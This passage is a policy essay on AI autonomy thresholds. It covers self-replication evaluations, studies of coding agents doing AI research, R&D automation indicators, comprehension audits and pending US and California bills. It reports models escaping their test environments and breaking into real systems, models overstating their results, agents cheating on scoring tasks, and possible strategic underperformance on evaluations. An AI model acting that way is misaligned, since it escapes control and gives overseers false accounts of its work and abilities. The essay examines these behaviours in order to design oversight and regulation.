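A model also has to get through every stage to replicate. With a 60% chance at each of four stages, it would get through all four only 13% of the time (0.6^4 ≈ 0.13). An average of 60% across the suite could therefore describe a model that usually fails to replicate. It could also describe a model that is excellent at three stages and very poor at the fourth, which a person could complete for it by, for example, opening a bank account.

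The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) put later models' success on its replication tests at about 60%, compared with 5% for models from 2023. The models that escaped their testing environments in the summer of 2026, and in some cases broke into real systems, showed some of the second group's skills outside a designed test. None of this demonstrates the whole sequence. Testing that would mean releasing a model to see if it survives, which nobody can do safely, so evaluators can only test the parts, much as Karnofsky's evaluators can only use harmless laboratory tasks. OpenAI moved replication to a category that includes risks it can't yet test properly. RepliBench suggests that a company could at least set a threshold for each part and start preparing when a model lacks only one or two.

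### Three studies of AI doing AI research

Three studies from 2026 tested AI systems on the research that produces better AI.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) examined research tasks that the company's employees had handed to coding agents. It estimated how long each task would have taken a person and how often the agents finished without human help. The success rates in the first two rows below come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The other two rows are rough calculations that draw METR's curve through each month's two success rates, assuming typical task lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

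| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 50 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

A curve through two points is weak evidence, especially as the 80% horizons fall well outside the range of the data. Still, it suggests that the agents became much more likely to finish long tasks but remained about as unreliable on short ones. Success in October also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs models for users.

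These rates depend on which tasks people chose to give the agents. Researchers who trust the agents more will give them harder work, so the success rate could fall even as the agents improve. Researchers might also learn which jobs suit an agent and stop assigning the others, which would raise the rate even if the agents stayed the same. The rates also depend on how success is defined. OpenAI's September figures left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed a person to step in, according to The Rundown AI.

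Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, set a much harder problem in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. Using thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the problem, but they had already seen the human method.

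That last detail is a serious problem for any rule that relies on such a test. An invention can no longer test a model's inventiveness once descriptions of it are in the model's training data. Evaluators would need a supply of good, unpublished discoveries, and AI companies are the most likely to have them.

For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions whose human answers were still unpublished. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two questions are far too few to establish a success rate, but the study measures whether an expert would accept the work, which a program can't score.

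### Finishing a task and inventing a method

OpenAI's study suggests fast progress towards automated research, while the other two suggest that automated research is some way off. The studies used different models, but I don't think that explains most of the difference in their findings.

Whoever assigns a task has already noticed a problem, judged that it was worth an afternoon, and known what a solution would look like. An agent that gets 46% of such tasks right saves that person a lot of work, but the person still chooses the direction. To invent a training method, an agent has to pick among many ideas that mostly won't work, decide how much effort to put into each, and notice when a promising result is an accident. A model that overstates its own results will be bad at noticing such accidents.

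METR's open-ended tasks show the same weakness. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The gap seems to be closing, since newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" on this work, while models a year ago were clearly below it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a similar result for routine work at Epoch AI, where none of six models met the standard expected of employees. The models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and struggled to pick out the important findings. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks.

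The two abilities have different consequences for a trigger. Finishing assigned tasks speeds up research that people direct, so Anthropic could be progressing at about twice its former pace, as METR estimates, even if its models are poor at inventing methods. METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, convert into a speed-up of about 1.7 times from AI alone. By that estimate, Anthropic would be below a threshold that counted only AI's contribution but above one that counted the total speed-up.

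Speed on a single task is easier to measure, but it doesn't convert directly into overall speed. For METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), two METR researchers ran a pilot in which participants had eight working hours to make a training script run faster. The researchers assigned each participant at random to either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, which is a speed-up of 1.8 times. If half of a research project consisted of such work and the other half didn't change, the whole project would go only

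1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 1.8) ≈ 1.3

times as fast. Random assignment makes this a much cleaner comparison than OpenAI's records, and more experiments of this kind, on a wider range of tasks, would be valuable. They would also have to include people working with no AI, if anyone still agrees to do that.

Version D needs the second ability before it can run its research programme without people, but it might not need much of it. The Darwin Gödel Machine has no particular skill at picking promising ideas. It makes many changes, scores them automatically and keeps the good ones. A company with enough computing power could do the same wherever a program can score the result, which includes a lot of AI research, such as METR's task of making a script run faster. So poor results on Epoch AI's test are decent evidence that D couldn't match a good research team, but weaker evidence that D couldn't improve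 its successor at all.

### Indicators from inside the company

An ability test also can't show how much of the research AI is already doing. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 indicators, most of which a company could collect from its ordinary records. They are interested in the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation can widen the gap by producing more work than people can review, or narrow it by freeing researchers to do the reviewing. Some of the indicators, with one way in which each could mislead, are:

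| Indicator | What it could reveal | How it could mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What AI systems have permission to do | Whether people still have to approve important steps | The approval may be a formality |
| Use of AI in high-stakes decisions | Whether people still choose the direction of research | Staff may adopt an AI's recommendation and record it as their own |
| How researchers spend their time | A shift from doing the work to checking it | Less time checking could mean better tools or less care |
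| Number of researchers | Whether AI is replacing them | A growing company may hire while it automates |
| Share of spending that goes to capital and not to staff | How far the company relies on machines | The price of chips may have changed |
| Attempts by AI systems to subvert the research | Whether the systems can be trusted with it | A count of zero may mean that nobody noticed |
| Defects that got past review | Whether the checks work | Some defects take months to appear |

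Chan and colleagues intend the indicators to be used together. If AI made more of the high-stakes decisions and its work also had more defects, that would be much more worrying than either change alone. They recommend that companies start with the easy indicators, such as permission lists and researchers' time, and that governments set up confidential reporting for the sensitive ones.

OpenAI already publishes a few figures of this type. Its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the heaviest use at $23,000 a day. These amounts show that researchers find the agents useful, but not whether anyone reads what the agents produce.

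*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) objects that such indicators lag behind events and leave open what value would be too high. The objection about lag is too broad, because Chan and colleagues include ability tests as leading indicators, and a permission list is out of date only until someone updates it. The paper is right about the missing levels, since Chan and colleagues proposed measurements that someone still has to turn into a rule, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has set a level at which its published metrics would trigger a limit.

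Bodkin and colleagues propose measuring how well staff understand the research they are responsible for. An independent auditor picks a piece of research, such as a change to a training recipe, and asks the responsible staff to explain it without help from AI. If nobody on the team understands the important parts, work that depends on that research stops until somebody does. Repeated failures have wider consequences. Staff must understand the design and what the code does, but they don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, which nobody in the industry can do reliably.

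This audit directly tests whether human supervision is real. Anthropic reported that by August 2026 Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work, meaning that Claude did most of a task from a general request while a person supervised and approved the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can supervise and approve work without understanding it. The reviewer who spends ten seconds on each of version B's repairs would count as a supervisor under Anthropic's definition but would probably fail the audit.

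Auditing a random sample is more likely to reveal common problems than rare ones. If nobody understands 10% of a company's research, an auditor who picks 20 pieces at random has an 88% chance of including at least one that nobody understands. If the figure is 1%, the chance is 18%. The auditor should therefore choose some pieces for their importance, especially changes to the tests that the next model must pass.

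### Errors that make a trigger late

Weak prompting and poor scaffolds make a model look less capable than it is, so safety requirements start too late. METR tries to avoid this by choosing and adjusting the scaffold before the main test, but its time is limited. For its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and used five tasks, while customers then have months to find a better scaffold. METR also said explicitly that it wasn't checking Anthropic's compliance with any particular threshold, so a company or regulator that used the evaluation as a compliance test would be relying on it too heavily.

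Anyone can build a better scaffold, so a developer can't wait for its own test to improve. The sensible remedy is to retest old models when a much better scaffold appears, and until then to assume that their true ability is somewhat higher than measured. Karnofsky's buffer makes this allowance in advance.

A model that recognises a test and underperforms also delays the trigger. Cohen worried that this would happen with the most capable agents, for which a delay would be worst. To check for underperformance when testing GPT-5 in 2025, METR used AI to review the model's written reasoning and asked OpenAI to answer a checklist about whether the results could be misleading. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. Reviewing reasoning works only while the reasoning is readable and reflects what the model is doing,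 and METR expected that extending this method to stronger models would take considerable work.

### Errors that make a trigger early

The same review of GPT-5 also caught many cases of cheating, which makes a model look more capable than it is because it satisfies the scoring program without doing the task. In METR's Frontier Risk Report, reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate, according to Metavert. Rescoring those runs corrects the time horizon, provided that people notice the cheating. Regulators should still be concerned after the correction, because an agent that breaks the rules to get a good score may be a bigger safety problem even if it is a poor engineer.

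Laboratory tasks are also tidier than real work. METR's tasks have clear instructions and results that a program can check, and the agents it tested did worse on messier tasks and when people judged the work as a whole. METR's estimates of how long the tasks take humans are probably too high as well, because the professionals it timed lacked the background an employee would have. Both errors lengthen the measured horizon, so a safety requirement tied to it would take effect before the model could do equivalent work in a real company.

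The effect may be large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons from OpenAI's and Google's internal data with METR-style horizons for the same models, which Naam estimated from the models' scores on Epoch AI's index. At 80% success, the estimated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a factor of 33 equals about a year and a half of growth.

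Part of this gap probably has nothing to do with task length. Naam discusses the objection that some of the assigned tasks may have been impossible. Suppose that 15% of them were, because of a missing file or a bad idea, and that *b* is 0.6 as before. To succeed at 80% of all the tasks, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the possible ones, which means odds of 16 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. That shortens the 80% horizon by another factor of five. A person would have failed at the impossible tasks too, so counting them against the agent makes it look less autonomous than it is. The 50% horizon is much less sensitive to impossible tasks, which is a reason to prefer it for records of real work, even though the 80% horizon is more precise on METR's tasks.

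The tidiness of test tasks also distorts results less for AI research than for most jobs. When D tries to make its successor's training faster, the goal is clear and a program can check the result. A regulator who divided every laboratory horizon by 33 to allow for the messiness of real work could therefore act far too late on AI research, the kind of work that matters most.

### Tests that models have outgrown

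Once a model completes nearly every task in a test suite, the suite can show little beyond a minimum level of capability. This can make safety requirements start early or late, depending on who has the burden of proof. If the requirements apply only after someone shows that the model has passed a threshold, they start late, because the suite can't show that. If they apply when the company can't show that the model is below the threshold, they start early. Anthropic was close to the second situation in February 2026, when it found it increasingly hard to rule out that a model had reached the lower of its two research thresholds.

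A rule could use both standards for different duties. If the threshold were 40 hours, duties that take little effort, such as keeping logs and telling the government, could begin when the top of a model's range passed it. The range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so those duties would already apply. A halt to development could wait until the bottom of the range also passed 40 hours. With a range that wide, the two dates would be almost a year apart or more, and the companies would have a good reason to pay for longer tests.

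## Whether a law could tie duties to autonomy

In May 2003, on the SL4 email list, Yudkowsky challenged the computer scientist Bill Hibbard to name one AI regulation that was specific enough to enforce and would improve the odds of a good outcome if a government tried to enforce it. The challenge, Yudkowsky wrote, had so far defeated every supporter of regulation. Three days later Hibbard (2003), in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, posted a draft. (SIAI was the Singularity Institute.)

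### Hibbard's draft

Earlier that month, Hibbard had complained in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003) that the institute ignored politics. He expected wealthy companies and governments to own the most powerful AI systems and give them values that served profit or military power, so he thought only a public movement for regulation could protect everyone else. Yudkowsky had predicted in *Creating Friendly AI* that any rules Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable".

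The draft covers any machine that learns and can perform at least N mathematical operations a second. A machine learns if its responses to inputs change over time. Hibbard guessed 10^15 for N, hoping to exclude ordinary software but include anything much more intelligent than people. Such a machine would be allowed to start with only one goal, human happiness, which it would recognise from faces, voices and body language. Harmless programs that needed more computing power could get exemptions, and courts would settle disputes with the help of expert witnesses.

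Hibbard described two ways to enforce this. Under the strict one, only a government project like the Manhattan Project could build such machines. Powerful chips would stop working in large clusters without an inspection certificate, and the police would recruit informers. Under the looser one, private projects could get licences if they accepted inspectors on their design teams and convinced them that the designs complied.

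Yudkowsky objected mainly to the duty, which he said an AI could satisfy by filling the world with tiny smiling mannequins. The rule would seem to work until the AI was powerful enough to do this. Hibbard replied that an intelligent machine would learn what makes people happy in the long run, much as a baby's liking for warmth and milk grows into love for its mother. I think Yudkowsky had the stronger argument, because an AI could understand happiness and still pursue the smiles.

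The draft's test for which machines the law would cover is now out of date. Three or four Nvidia A100 chips at their rated speed reach 10^15 operations a second, so the law would require a spam filter that retrained itself every night on four of them to have a concern for human happiness, unless it was exempted. A finished language model arguably wouldn't count as learning, because its weights stay fixed, though the run that trained it would. Hibbard knew the number might be wrong, and one of the "wild cards" he listed was an AI that reached human level with a ten-thousandth of N.

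### Waiting for intelligent machines

Hibbard didn't want the rule in force in 2003, because he thought regulation would be counterproductive while there were many experiments and nothing close to real intelligence. He expected real machine intelligence to be decades away, with years or decades more before any explosive growth, because even a very capable machine would need a lot of experience before it could use its intelligence well. He thought that once machines began to surprise people, the public would demand action and politicians would respond. He also doubted that anyone could hide the first intelligent machines for long in a wealthy, open society with plenty of whistleblowers.

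This approach also sets a trigger, since requirements would begin when machines' visible abilities alarm the public. It leaves early research unregulated, which Goertzel also wanted. But it works only if the time between the first alarming machines and the dangerous ones is longer than it takes to pass a law and staff an agency.

### Four tests for a legal trigger

Yudkowsky's demand for something specific and enforceable breaks down into four tests:

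1. A court can apply the definition.
2. Someone outside the company can obtain the evidence.
3. Some body has the authority and the competence to decide.
4. The duty begins before the harm.

Hibbard's draft does fairly well on the last three, since inspectors can count chips and meet with designers before a machine is complete. It does worst on the first. How well an autonomy trigger does depends on whether it refers to what a system can do or what it is allowed to do.

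| Test | Ability to act and do AI research unaided | Permission to do so |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Definition | Needs an agreed set of tests and a pass mark | Can list the steps that require a person's approval |
| Evidence | Access to the model, and weeks of skilled work | The company's access records and logs |
| Decision | Experts may disagree for months | An inspector can settle most cases, but not whether an approval was a formality |
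| Timing | Early, if the pass mark is low | On the day the company grants the permission |

A trigger based on permission is easier to enforce, but may leave no time to build safeguards. A trigger based on ability becomes easier to enforce if the developer carries the burden of proof, as under Hibbard's looser scheme. Safety requirements would then apply to version D unless its developer showed a court that it can't run a research programme by itself.

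### Where the law already mentions autonomy

Annex XIII of the EU's AI Act lists what the European Commission should consider when it designates a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk. Most of the criteria concern size and reach, such as the number of parameters, the training compute and the number of business users. One covers the model's tested capabilities, including its "level of autonomy" and the tools it can use. The Act sets no minimum level of autonomy and no test for it. A court reviewing a designation would therefore only have to decide whether the Commission had weighed the criteria properly, not whether the model was autonomous enough. That makes the vagueness tolerable, but developers still can't work out in advance how much autonomy would bring their models under the stricter duties.

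The EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, goes further. Its safety chapter lists loss of control as one of four risks that signatories must always assess, and describes it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The possible sources it gives include self-replication, self-improvement, and models that autonomously create or improve other AI systems. The chapter applies only to models that the Act treats as posing systemic risk, usually because of their training compute. For those models, autonomy affects what the developer has to study, and the developer proposes how much risk is acceptable.

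California's SB 53 mentions autonomy in its definition of catastrophic risk, which covers the risk of a model contributing to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The model might contribute by evading the control of its developer or user, or by acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

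"Meaningful" is hard to apply in advance. If version B's reviewer spends ten seconds on each repair, a regulator could struggle to decide whether the review is meaningful. After a disaster, the judgment is much easier because a court can ask what the reviewer saw that day and what a careful person would have noticed, as courts routinely do in negligence cases. So the wording may be good enough for assigning responsibility but still be a poor trigger for precautions.

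SB 53's incident reports also come late. A developer must report a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. If a model escapes its testing environment and breaks into another company's servers, as some did in the summer of 2026, but nobody is hurt, that heading doesn't apply. The incident might fall under another heading, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If the model got out through a security gap without deceiving its developer, neither heading would apply.

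The parts of SB 53 that apply before any harm occurs suit version D better. Large developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and must send summaries of their assessments to the state. But the law doesn't set a level of autonomy at which a developer must do more.

Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 American bill, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, that would make developers above a compute threshold submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before release. The results, on matters such as self-replication and automated AI development, would then help Congress decide what rules to write. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) gives the purpose as ensuring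 that regulation is based on empirical testing. Testing before writing the rules is sensible if there is time for it.

### The proposals of late 2026

By early December, Congress was considering three bills to regulate the most advanced models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Anthropic had circulated its own draft, summarised in *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), and Amodei proposed five principles for legislation in November. On 8 December, California state senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) examines it in detail.

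| Proposal | What brings the duty into force | Duty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | The government finds an advanced model dangerous | The government can block it, but there are no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | A developer wants to release an advanced model | The developer needs approval first |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | A developer wants to use an advanced model, inside or outside the company | Government evaluators test it against government standards; the agency can also limit the growth of capabilities and require human oversight |
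| Anthropic's draft | A foreseeable, imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls | The government can block release or use |
| Amodei's waiting period | A new model has significantly greater capabilities | The developer waits 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models |
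| California SB 27 | A very large developer changes the weights of a model trained with over 10^25 operations | The developer waits, for a period not yet set, before using it for AI research |

None of these makes autonomy the trigger. The SAFE AI Act comes closest, because it would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. The draft also applies before internal use, so it would cover version D even if D were never released. MONITOR's approval requirement would not cover D in that case, because it depends on release.

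However, SAFE leaves the agency to decide how much oversight is enough. This is probably wise, because Anthropic had to clarify its own research threshold twice in a year, and Congress can't amend a law that often. But the agency then needs people who can write the definition and check it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a similar federal plan, warns that such a requirement is binding only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every new model. It suggests that because there are roughly five leading developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

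Time is a bigger problem. The emergency power to halt a model would begin almost immediately, but most of SAFE's measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill on 1 January 2027, they would start in July 2028. Lifland and colleagues put their median dates for AI that fully automates AI research in 2027, one of them in May. Those forecasts could easily be wrong by years, but if they are right, the gap Hibbard relied on between the public's first alarm and the danger would already be too short.

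Anthropic's draft is weakest on timing. The most serious effects of D's research would come through its successors, so a government that had to show an imminent risk could rarely act against D itself. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. Amodei's later principles are considerably stronger. They would let the government block internal training as well as releases if the risk to the public was unacceptable, even if it was not imminent. Companies would also have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has. These triggers do well on the first two tests because everyone can tell when a training run has started.

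### What a waiting period does and doesn't restrict

Amodei presents the wait as a way to draw a line within a wide range of activities. At one end, AI makes the arithmetic on a company's chips a little more efficient. At the other, which he calls full recursive self-improvement, models build their successors without any human intervention or understanding.

But the wait applies equally to those two. The new model can do neither during the 60 to 90 days and both afterwards, so a company could run D with nobody watching on day 91. The wait is valuable because it limits how fast the loop repeats and gives evaluators time to find problems, but a law meant to keep people in charge would need a separate requirement for that.

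A waiting period may not slow research much either. Gould and Bostock (2026) point out in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly behind. (ASI is artificial superintelligence.) If the new model would have made research 20% faster, an invented figure, the company does in 60 days with the old model what would have taken 50 with the new one, so it loses ten days per generation rather than 60.

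Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's takeoff model, so they are not independent. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic's own 14-day wait to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. A longer wait would help more, and Amodei would let an agency extend the wait substantially.

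SB 27 puts the same idea in a form a court could apply. The waiting period would restart whenever a covered model's weights change, even in a small update, so nobody would have to judge which models are significantly more capable. During that period, the developer could still train the model, test it, sell access to it and use it for security. From April 2027, the bill would also cap the share of computing power that the largest developers use for AI research.

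The bill's main weakness is its compute threshold. Models trained with less than 10^25 operations are exempt, and Lifland and colleagues think algorithms are improving fast enough that a new small model could outperform the older large models allowed after the wait. A company could then do its research with small models, and the law would barely affect it. They also object that independent checks on how developers report their computing power wouldn't start until October 2028, 18 months after the cap. They support the bill and advised one of its sponsors, which makes these criticisms more convincing.

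### How much human involvement is enough

In September 2025, more than 200 public figures, including several Nobel laureates, called on governments to agree on international red lines for AI by the end of 2026. A red line is something no developer may do, whatever its safeguards. One of the campaign's examples was AI that can copy or significantly improve itself without explicit human authorisation. This example drew on a 2024 statement by the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Under that statement, which Bodkin and colleagues quote, no AI system should be able to do this "without explicit human approval and assistance".

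Today's companies could be on either side of this line, depending on what counts as AI improving itself. AI already writes most of their code, helps to design chips, and grades the answers that other models learn from. If any of these uses counts, every leading developer crossed the line long ago. If only fully autonomous improvement counts, a company can stay on the permitted side by employing one person to approve each successor D builds. The word "assistance" seems to imply more human involvement than that, but how much more is unclear.

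A law could set a maximum share of research that AI may lead. At Anthropic that share was 26% in August 2026, but AI was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work. Anthropic would have exceeded a limit of 25% but not one of 30%, though the risk does not obviously differ between those two levels. The company could also avoid counting a project as AI-led by having a person write its first page.

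Requiring people to make certain decisions, such as whether to start a large training run, is more promising, but a company's records can't show whether the person who made a decision understood it.

Some researchers doubt that any precise line would work. Bodkin and colleagues cite interviews with 25 AI researchers, 14 of whom ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk. One of them said that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it has to do with the intelligence explosion it is supposed to prevent. Most laws have this problem to some extent; people find speed limits useful, for example, even though they don't define dangerous driving. The comparison fails where companies can redesign their research to stay under the limit, because drivers have no similar way around a speed limit.

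### Comprehension audits as a trigger

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which would directly test people's understanding of what their AI is doing. An audit would be an unusual legal trigger because it doesn't measure the AI. The duty to stop would apply when people lose track of what their AI is doing, however capable it is.

The unit of the audit is a "contribution", which might be an experiment and its conclusion, a change to a training recipe or a new dataset. A contribution can be any size, even hundreds of agent runs, and whoever directed the work and accepted the results answers for all of it. This solves much of the problem of D's ten thousand experiments a week. An auditor would ask why the company believed the conclusion D drew from them and changed the next training run because of it, rather than asking about each experiment.

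The procedure resembles the oral examination of a doctoral thesis:

- Auditors work inside the company for months, so that they know its methods.
- The team gets too little notice to learn the material from scratch. What counts is what its members understood when they approved the work.
- In the meeting, which might last 90 minutes, the team can use AI to find and display files but not to produce answers.
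- The grade is a pass, a conditional pass with a deadline for improvement, or a failure.
- After a failure, the company can't release or use any system that depends on the contribution until the team fixes the problem. Repeated failures can suspend the team's right to release anything and force the company to withdraw earlier releases.
- The team can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in place while it does.

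This approach looks better than most of the alternatives on the four tests. The evidence is a recorded meeting, the auditors and the review board decide, and the restriction can begin before a flawed model is in use. The definition is the weak point, because two good auditors could disagree about whether an answer showed adequate understanding. Regulators accept this kind of judgement elsewhere. Bodkin and colleagues compare it with licensing nuclear plant operators, although nuclear engineers have a well-tested theory of how a reactor behaves and nobody has one for large AI models.

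The audits would not catch a team that understands exactly how D improves its successor but lets D run anyway because everything looks fine and a competitor is close behind. Understanding a dangerous project helps people stop it, but somebody still needs a reason and the authority to do so. The audits would therefore work best alongside a rule about which decisions people must make.

Audits would slow research down, and by more as AI does a larger share of it, which is an advantage in a rule about autonomy. One OpenAI researcher quoted by Bodkin and colleagues says that he barely looks at raw code anymore, and another says there is little choice but to have one AI read the output of another. Competition would push companies towards research that no human follows if the alternative were slower research, but an audit would give all of them the same reason to accept the slower pace.

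### Whether such rules entrench large companies

Rules with high fixed costs can protect the companies that already lead, and those companies have the most influence over what the rules say. Suppose evaluations, auditors and lawyers cost a company $30 million a year. That would be 0.3% of revenue for a company that brings in $10 billion, but half of revenue for a start-up that brings in $60 million.

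In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, which means bending regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to restrain.

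The usual reply is that these rules can exempt small companies. Revenue tests in state law already exempt many of them, and SB 27's cap and wait apply only to developers that have spent over $1 billion on frontier AI research in a year. A waiting period also burdens the leading companies most, since they gain the most from using their newest models in research. Under SB 27, a start-up that rented a new model on the day of its release could use it for AI research immediately, while the company that built it had to wait.

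That exemption helps smaller competitors, but it also creates a loophole. Lifland and colleagues worry that the largest developers would let start-ups do the research and then acquire the results, perhaps by buying the start-ups. The less a law burdens small companies, the more useful they become to a large one that wants to avoid it. A rule could cover research that anyone does on a large developer's behalf, but proving who the research was for would take the kind of investigation that bright-line rules are supposed to make unnecessary.

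Licensing is more likely than a waiting period to entrench the leading companies. Under MONITOR, a newcomer that had built an advanced model would need approval before earning anything from it, while older companies kept selling theirs. Hibbard's strict scheme would have limited competition the most, since it made the government the only legal developer.

I don't think the objection defeats an autonomy trigger. A company's motives don't make a waiting period ineffective, and Anthropic's leaked draft suggests that a company writing rules for itself may be more tempted to weaken them than to make them expensive for others. The draft would have let developers pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. Amodei has since said that federal law should mostly set a minimum that states can exceed, and that complying with it shouldn't protect companies from lawsuits.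 Both positions, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and supports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, would limit what a company could gain by shaping the federal rules. But the concern is a good reason for someone other than the developers to set the thresholds and to choose and pay the auditors.
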